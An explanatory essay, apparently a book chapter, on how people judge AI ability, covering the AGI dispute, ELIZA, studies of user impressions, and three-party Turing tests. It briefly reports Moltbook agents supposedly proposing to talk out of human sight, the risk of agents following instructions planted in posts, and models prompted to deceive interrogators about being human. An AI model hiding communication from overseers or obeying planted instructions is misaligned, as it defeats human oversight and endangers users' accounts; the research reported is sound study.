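In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald et al. (2023) make a distinction that is easier to test. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning and on keeping track of a situation. They judged the models of the time surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" on functional tasks, which often required special training or help from other software.

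They base the distinction on neuroscience findings that the two competences rely on different brain mechanisms. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on the debate over machine understanding, describes the evidence from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. Some of them have trouble forming sentences but can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what other people are thinking.

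These patients show that much of thought can survive without much language. They can't show whether good language can exist without thought, which is what an observer of chatbots needs to know. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) also cautions that two abilities may use separate machinery in an adult even if they depended on each other while the person was growing up. Language may also shape thinking in ways that the tests for aphasic patients do not pick up.

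The distinction is useful even without the brain evidence, because we can score models on each side of it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted tests of human cognitive ability to score GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Both models received full marks for writing ability, meaning clear thought, organisation and sentence structure. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, scores rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and from 4 to 10 for mathematics. The writing test is coarse (the sample task is a paragraph on the benefits of exercise), and a good editor might have preferred one model's prose, but someone who compared the models on that test alone would have seen no progress.

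### The 2026 dispute over human-level intelligence

In a Comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that current language models are already AGI. They informally define AGI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do," as quoted by commenters on Daily Nous. They say there is no sharp threshold, but that we recognise clear cases, such as people.

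According to Erika Johnson in the University of California's account of the essay, Chen and colleagues think general intelligence does not require perfection, which no human expert has, and need not cover every task, work the way a human brain does, or exceed human ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

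This argument is better than the one based on impressive essays because it relies mostly on performance that somebody has checked. Fluent conversation places a system only in the lowest tier.

In the main reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They say researchers originally used the term for systems that are robust, flexible and able to transfer what they know to new situations, and that success on known tests shows much less, especially when developers train models on similar material. They cite medical studies in which models answered correctly even with key information missing, but gave unstable answers when the questions changed slightly.

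Some of their evidence is weak. They cite studies from 2023 of how much of people's work AI could do, but those studies are about much older systems. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that forecast depends on how firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic effects out of their definition for a similar reason.

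Their point about reliability is much stronger. Chen and colleagues respond to the complaint that models make things up by noting that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. But people usually have some idea of what they don't know. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news outlets under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This fits the scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 received 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations.

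The two sides also disagree about whether it matters how a system produces its answers. Chen and colleagues say that we don't look inside people's heads before calling them intelligent, so we shouldn't demand it of machines. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen, without any sign of wider understanding. That is a fair warning, but we would find out what the pigeons can't do by giving them a different task. Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they say that similar behaviour provides "no insight" into the processes behind it, because behaviour that would be very unlikely without an ability is evidence of that ability.

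Maudlin makes the point better. In a shop, he says, a glance is enough to identify a piece of fruit. If he knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. The fruit hasn't changed, but a fake is now more likely to look like it. Similarly, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person.

"Much weaker evidence" of general intelligence is enough for people because we already know that human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember what a friend said yesterday, so we can safely assume it without a test. GPT-5, by contrast, received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Chen and colleagues can reply that they have direct evidence from many fields and don't need to infer the rest, but they then need to say which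 gaps would count against general intelligence. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory loss, and does not think that such deficits rule out general intelligence. The comparison is good, but such deficits might still concern an employer who wanted a system to do a whole job.

Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, sees a conflict between the essay's definition of AGI and its reply to critics. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks that humans can do. When critics object that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand anthropocentric and point out that Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. Story accepts that a disembodied alien could be intelligent but doubts that it would meet their definition. Will Conner objects to the essay's treatment of autonomy. The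 essay concedes that models don't form independent goals and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Conner thinks that forming new goals in new situations may be necessary for general intelligence, and that the comparison with the oracle doesn't show otherwise.

### What the definitions require

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program that had learned ten thousand tasks through enormous amounts of practice might do well on the first definition if the environments resembled its training, but it could do badly on Chollet's because it needed so much practice. Chen and colleagues reject efficiency as a requirement,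 arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but the faster learner would probably do better at a newly invented game.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

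| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

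The total score is easy to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally for breadth, and nobody knows whether the remaining 43 points are harder to gain than the first 57. A system with no long-term memory could score 90 and still be unable to remember its user's name the next day. But the framework does list what AGI would require, and anyone can check a model against it. Marcus is one of its many authors, and every item on the list is something a system has to do, which makes the disagreement over mechanism seem smaller than it did at first.

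### "AGI has arrived"

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said, "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said that, personally, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which promotes research on general intelligence, therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers had proposed.

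If Chen and colleagues are right, Huang dated AGI at least seven months too late, because earlier models already qualified. Brockman thought people might come to date the creation of AGI to Astra, so he was presumably applying a stricter standard.

Astra has a serious case for general intelligence under Chollet's definition. It scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

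Hendrycks and colleagues would give considerable weight to memory. Their sample questions include reminding a user of a grocery list from earlier and applying a new format that the user explained during the week. The results that AGI Society highlights mostly concern other abilities. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These uneven scores are consistent with the critics' complaint about reliability, but without human scores on the same tests, they don't show that Astra falls below a well-educated adult.

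Marcus answered Huang with a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. It consists of ten very different tasks, and completing at least eight would be strong evidence that a system is general. The test provides a way to check Huang's claim. Mollick's statement in November that AI was "almost" there is also easier to dispute than either executive's statement, because he defined AGI.

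AGI Society also found that some of the evidence surrounding the claims came from other systems. It had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' tiers. If one model holds the conversation, another wins the medal and a third solves the research problem, the field has a broad range of abilities, but no single system has yet demonstrated them all.

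## How observers form impressions of a system's ability

ELIZA is useful for studying impressions because hardly anyone now thinks the program understood anything. Any understanding its users saw in it came from the users themselves.

### What ELIZA did and what its users saw

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the program in enough detail to show how little it needed. ELIZA scans the user's sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates, which cut the sentence into pieces, and each template has rules for building a reply from those pieces. Take the sentence "It seems that you hate me". One template is

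(0 YOU 0 ME)

where each 0 stands for any number of words. It cuts the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule that goes with it is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 stands for the third piece. ELIZA puts "hate" in the gap and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It would treat "envy" or "photograph" in the same way, since nothing in the program depends on what the word means.

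Some refinements make the replies seem attentive. Keywords are ranked, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" outranks "I", and ELIZA prints a question about whom specifically the user has in mind. Weizenbaum had noticed that people who say "everybody" are usually thinking of someone specific. The program also uses all of a template's replies before it repeats one. When "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence, ELIZA stores a reworded copy, which it can print later if the user types something without keywords.

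That last trick probably explains the best moment in the published dialogue. A woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types only "Bullies", and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. Probably "bullies" was not a keyword and the program printed what it had stored, but the response reads like a therapist making a connection.

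Weizenbaum had tried ELIZA with dictionaries of no more than about 50 keywords. He compensated for its lack of knowledge by having it play a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker herself supplies this assumption, and that she then credits her partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability.

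Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many, or how he had tried to convince them. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of the best-known story, which concerns his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

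People now call this the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as a readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols assembled by a computer. The secretary's request is weaker evidence for the effect than its fame suggests, because someone could want privacy while writing in a diary without thinking the diary understood her. Weizenbaum's other users, who took the program for a person, fit the definition better.

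### Why the inference comes naturally

People in ordinary conversation don't check whether the other person has understood every sentence. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's comparison with a cocktail party, where a guest who hasn't fully understood a remark can still keep the conversation going with a reply that seems appropriate. Weizenbaum thought people had to do this even in serious discussion, because they can't probe one another's understanding to its limits, and he didn't consider it cheating.

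People habitually judge what a speaker knows by how fluently they talk, and this works well when the speaker is a person. Someone who talks fluently about kidney disease for ten minutes has nearly always studied it, because it is hard to learn the phrases without learning much of the medicine. A program can produce the same speech for other reasons, but listeners formed this habit with people and don't automatically adjust it for programs.

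Weizenbaum thought the ability to draw valid conclusions was a better test of understanding than the ability to keep a conversation going. Teachers test pupils this way when they check what the pupils can conclude from a lesson. ELIZA could not have passed this test, because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Weizenbaum also admitted that one of the program's main aims so far had been to hide its lack of understanding. He argued that a more useful program would show what it did not understand, so that the user could supply what was missing.

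Shrager argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, not as a chatbot. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper proposes experiments of this kind, in which researchers would degrade ELIZA's replies step by step and record when users stopped finding them credible. Six decades later, ELIZA serves mainly as a baseline in Turing tests, and other researchers have run experiments on people's impressions using language models.

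### Generalising from one answer to another

A user who has seen a few of a system's answers has to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function and measured it with a survey. Each participant first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

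For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Most people infer nothing about a system's arithmetic from a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example. The revisions people made were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, predicted which pairs would change people's minds much better than a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right.

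People's generalisations matter because they decide what to use a model for. An ordinary exam gives every model the same questions, but a user gives a model the questions it seems able to answer. Vafa and colleagues write its performance in use as

Σ h(x|f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, given what the user has seen of model f, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not. A better model has more questions with t equal to 1, but it can also change h for the worse.

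They give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who works out that the first model can only do arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions, and it will get them all right. The second seems good at mathematics in general, so the user asks it questions in all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, it gets a third of the questions wrong, although it can do everything the first model can and more.

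To see whether real models behave like this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569, when the user would rely on any answer that seemed more than 50% likely to be correct. When the user required 99%, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

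The reversal appears in the table but is very small. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. By that measure, people would give GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, this gap could be due to chance. The results still support the conclusion that people were about as overconfident in the best model's errors as in the worst model's, so the best model's greater ability did not help them see where it would fail.

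Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly worked out where one player stood after a series of position swaps in a football match, then failed an almost identical question. People who saw the first answer had raised their estimate that the model would get the second right. The scores are weak evidence of how an experienced user would judge a current system, because all eight models are now several generations old and the survey tested what people infer from a single answer. A 2026 model is unlikely to fail the football question, but the arithmetic of h and t applies to any model whose abilities are uneven in ways that people's are not.

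### Explanations and reasoning text

A model's answer usually comes with an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read models' answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra text did not make the answers more accurate or help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

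Length is a reasonable cue to what a person knows, because people rarely write three careful paragraphs about something they know nothing about. It is a poorer cue with a model, which can write three paragraphs as easily as one. Galdin and Silbert found a similar loss of signal in job applications, though there the reader was judging the applicant rather than the model. Steyvers and colleagues partly corrected people's estimates of a model's accuracy by changing the wording of its explanations to match how confident it was.

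Reasoning systems also show readers their intermediate steps, which look even more informative. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps influence later ones. They used reasoning text that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for easy school mathematics problems. They chose a sentence in the text, deleted each earlier sentence in turn, and had the model write the chosen sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

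Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the only one that had influenced the chosen sentence. They also saw what the model had written when the influential sentence was missing. The average score was 29%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Experience with AI, a background in science or engineering, and taking longer over a question made no difference. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

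One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The chosen sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to write about what it should find first. Most readers would look instead for the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but without that sentence the model could still read the figure in the problem.

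The example also shows that a reader could fail the test and still judge correctly that the reasoning is sound. Deleting a sentence may change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem, and both models solved all of these problems. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's text and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance, so the way Qwen-3's text read misled them. The result is evidence against trusting one kind of impression, the feeling of having watched a machine think and seen how it reached its answer.

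Critics often argue that the way people talk about AI leads others to overestimate it, as when journalists write that models "think" and "decide". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 815 participants, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Most participants read articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions that either used humanlike language or avoided it. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it would match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

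The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for comparing two hypotheses, and these favoured no effect for all but one of the pooled outcomes. The pooled evidence was inconclusive about whether wording affected readers' expectations of AI matching human teachers, but for articles about language models alone there was weak evidence that it did. A fifth group read openly alarming articles, and their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, so a single sitting was enough to change some opinions.

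The participants spent less than an hour reading descriptions of AI, and they read nothing that a model had written for them. Years of exposure to such language might still have an effect. But if humanlike wording in an article does so little, the ELIZA effect probably comes more from getting an apt reply. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what the program was and still asked for privacy.

### The effect of choosing the best sample

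All of these experiments controlled what participants saw, but outside the laboratory, observers usually see output that someone has selected. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, its most famous sample was a news story about scientists who discover a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI labelled the story as machine-written in ten tries, and even the best of the ten described the unicorns as having four horns.

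Suppose a weak model writes an impressive passage one time in ten and a strong model does so nine times in ten. If the weak model tries ten times, the chance that every passage fails to impress is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the best of the ten will impress about 65% of the time. A reader trying to work out which kind of model wrote a passage starts with a 20% belief that it was the strong one.

| What the reader sees (figures invented) | Strong model | Weak model | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
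|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage, taken at random, impresses | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 69% |
| The best of ten passages impresses | Almost 1 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 28% |
| The best of 100 passages impresses | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | 1 | 20% |

The passage may be identical in each row, but how easily a weak model could have produced it differs. A reader who doesn't know the number of tries can't tell which row applies, and labels like OpenAI's are easily lost when people share a passage. Whoever ran the ten tries could have given much better evidence by reporting how many were good.

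*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes between the distribution a model has learned and a single sample from it. The sample also depends on settings the reader never sees, such as how strongly the software favours the most likely token. A claim about the model's ability is a claim about the distribution under stated settings, so one sample is weak evidence for it, even if it was not cherry-picked.

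Selection affected the record of ELIZA too. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, report that Weizenbaum's archive contains many conversations with the program that he edited by hand. The Eliza Archaeology project found several versions of the famous dialogue. In one from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. The project's researchers think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation. Most of the changes in the passages they compare are to the woman's lines, so they don't show that ELIZA was worse than it looked. But readers can't tell from the published text how typical the exchange was.

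Lane and colleagues restored ELIZA's original code, about 2,600 lines including its supporting software, and in December 2024 got it running on an emulated computer of the period. Anyone with a suitable machine can now type to ELIZA and see all its replies, including the dull ones.

### Moltbook

In early 2026 a much larger audience went through all of this in about a week. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January. It looked like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents were supposed to post, while people could watch. The agents were mostly language models that users had connected to their own computers and messaging accounts through a program now called OpenClaw. People soon spread screenshots of agents discussing whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, and proposing to talk where humans could not read along.

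Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the agents' joint activity "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Elon Musk described it as the very early stages of the singularity, the point at which humans can no longer control or predict AI progress. Both were reacting to what the agents seemed to be doing together, which went beyond what any single agent had written.

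Researchers at the security firm Wiz then got into the site's database, which its makers had left open, and found that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing stopped people from registering agents in bulk or from posing as an agent and posting directly. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, traced three of the most popular screenshots about private communication. Two led to accounts of people marketing AI messaging products, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

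Even the posts that agents did write were weak evidence of what observers saw in them. Models learn from a lot of science fiction and Reddit threads, and a forum for AI agents is an obvious cue to imitate both. An agent's owner could also tell it what to write about. People also chose which posts to share. To use invented figures, if one post in 10,000 were uncanny, a site with 200,000 posts would have 20 uncanny ones, and people would share those.

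Some of what Moltbook appeared to show was real. Thousands of people had given language models access to their files and accounts and left them to read and write on a public site, where any post might contain instructions that another agent would follow. The open database exposed the keys that controlled the agents' accounts. Karpathy soon conceded that much of the content was spam and scams and that he might have overhyped what was there that week. He was still interested in the scale, because he knew of no earlier case of so many capable agents sharing one persistent space. That claim was about how people had connected the systems, so anyone could check it without interpreting the posts.

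### When impressions run too low

The same habits can make people underrate a system. In Vafa and colleagues' data, people were more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of revision if the system had answered the first question wrong and 32% if it had answered correctly. Easy questions seem to matter most. People learn nothing about a system's ability in chemistry when it correctly answers a simple question about colour, but they are more likely to revise their view of that ability if it gets the colour wrong.

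First impressions are a reasonable guide to a person's ability, but they can mislead when a system's abilities are as uneven as those described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An observer who first saw such a system fail to count objects would have expected far too little of its ability in science. A strong model makes few mistakes in a short trial, so most users will see only successes and expect too much, while a few will see an absurd error and dismiss the system.

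Weizenbaum described how a speaker's favorable impression of a conversation partner can collapse. The speaker explains away odd replies for as long as the explanations remain plausible. When they become too strained, the speaker may abandon the impression entirely and decide that the other party is not so smart after all. Having overestimated the other party, the speaker may well go on to underestimate it.

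Weizenbaum also noticed that people lose respect for a program once they know how it works. An observer who understands the procedure thinks "I could have written that" and starts to see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. This was the right conclusion about ELIZA, and Weizenbaum wrote his paper to bring it about. It is less safe for language models, because someone who knows that a model predicts the next token still doesn't know what it has learned in order to do so. Lin lists "just autocomplete" among the slogans that turn a true fact about training into a verdict on the whole system. People who believe another slogan, that models are the average of the internet, take bland prose as a sign of a mediocre model, although the blandness may come from the developer's settings and disappear with a different prompt.

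Sharing also selects for failures. If a model gives an absurd answer once in a hundred tries, someone who asks it a hundred questions has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and a million users asking one question each will get about 10,000 in total. An observer who follows the model's critics may see only these failures.

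## Turing tests and preference votes

Experimenters can avoid selective sharing by deciding which systems people see and recording every verdict. The verdicts are still impressions, but we know how people formed them. Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

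The most famous figures attached to the test come from Turing's prediction that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about computers around the year 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test because it had fooled a third of the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, say the organisers mistook the prediction for a pass mark. The chatbot's makers had also presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and patchy knowledge.

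People disagree about what Turing thought a pass would show. Temtsin and colleagues quote his description of the game as a "criterion for 'thinking'". Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing wanted a way to decide whether to treat a machine as intelligent, because he considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which, if the examiner asks difficult questions, can separate a student who understands a subject from one who has learned it "parrot fashion".

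Many experimenters have used a simpler two-party test, in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. The results are hard to interpret because judges often mistake real people for machines. *Who are you?* reports one such test in which judges took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a human in 49.7% of games but recognised actual humans in only 66%. In the three-party version, every judge compares the machine with a real person.

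### Machines that passed

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for at most five minutes, then had to say which was the human. A system's win rate is the share of its games in which the interrogator picked it as the human, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

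| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt without it contained only the instruction to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that the model was human, along with some background about the game and recent news. Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 people and 15-minute conversations. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 won 59% of its games with the persona. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

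The persona made such a difference because interrogators paid more attention to how witnesses talked than to what they knew. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's style of language. Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, since a witness who doesn't know things is probably a person. A model that answers every question correctly in tidy prose is therefore easier to recognize as a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models had won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing off their knowledge.

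This makes the win rate a poor measure of ability. GPT-4.5's win rate doubled with the persona, although its abilities were the same. GPT-4o can write working code and ELIZA only rearranges its user's words, yet interrogators chose them as the human about equally often. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is.

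They reject the idea that models pass only through superficial tricks, since a model must seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This is partly right. A program that cannot follow a conversation will lose, as ELIZA did, and ELIZA's failure also shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. But once a system can keep up a friendly chat, more intelligence doesn't help it win, and it may have to hide some of what it knows.

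GPT-4.5's 73% also doesn't quite show that it was indistinguishable from a person, because reversing every verdict would have identified the real person in 73% of those games. There was a noticeable difference, and most interrogators mistook it for evidence that GPT-4.5 was the human.

### A machine that failed, and one that passed in Finnish

Temtsin and colleagues wanted to follow Turing's instructions more closely. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran 37 games between a person and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and another 37 in which a man pretended to be a woman. Interrogators had no time limit. The machine failed badly by the comparison Turing proposed, because interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 games but identified the man and the woman correctly in only 16 of 37.

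Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' models passed. Their own data lend little support to this explanation, because longer games did not produce more accurate verdicts. GPT-5 also passed in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, which were about as long as the average human-machine game in Temtsin and colleagues' study (about 14 minutes).

A better explanation is that Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", although they also told it to make grammatical errors and leave out punctuation. In *Judging the Judges*, described below, Rathi, Bergen and Jones found that judges gave excessive formality as one reason for deciding that a witness was an AI. GPT-4-Turbo is also an older model, and Jones and Bergen note that interrogators in earlier three-party tests had spotted older language models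 more than 90% of the time.

GPT-4-Turbo may also have failed partly because of who questioned it. It claimed to be a student at the university where the experiment took place, so its interrogators could ask about a place they knew. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, undergraduates paired with fellow students were harder to fool than people on Prolific. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed to GPT-4-Turbo's failure.

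Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the model passed by their preregistered standard.

The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write a suitable prompt, rather than inventing a persona themselves. The resulting prompt contained advice not to try to seem intelligent or helpful, and to use short answers, minor hesitations, occasional inconsistency and an imperfect memory. After the San Diego study, Bergen had said that models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out when asked, though it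 is a newer model and the researchers added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

The length of the Finnish games, 30 to 100 minutes, overstates how closely judges questioned the model. Each judge asked only about five questions and was also answering another participant's questions. Counting replies, that makes roughly ten messages per conversation, compared with a median of eight in the five-minute games in San Diego and 22 in the 15-minute ones.

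With 36 games, the result is also imprecise. Of the judges who decided, 52% were right, but the true rate could plausibly be from 35% to 69%. In this kind of test a machine passes when researchers fail to find a difference, so a small experiment makes passing easier. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, which their interrogators could reliably spot, but the Finnish experiment had no such check.

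Its most useful finding is that colloquial Finnish often misled judges. Sixteen judges treated it as a sign of a human writer, in a total of 23 assessments. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. Slang also helped make the machine convincing in San Diego. People seem to have learned that chatbots write formally, and this belief misleads them when someone has told a chatbot to write informally.

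### What readers notice and what they miss

People who see a conversation on social media can't ask the chatbot anything. Rathi and colleagues tested how much this matters by having 50 people each read 50 transcripts of conversations between a student and either a human or an AI. The readers correctly identified whether the student was talking to a human or an AI 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the students themselves, and the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier study by the same group had found a much larger gap, but its readers and the people who held the conversations came from different populations.

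Readers recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. GPT-4o passed as human 30% of the time with a minimal prompt. When the prompt told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes, it passed 84% of the time, more often than the real people did. Instructions about style were enough to change most readers' verdicts on the same model.

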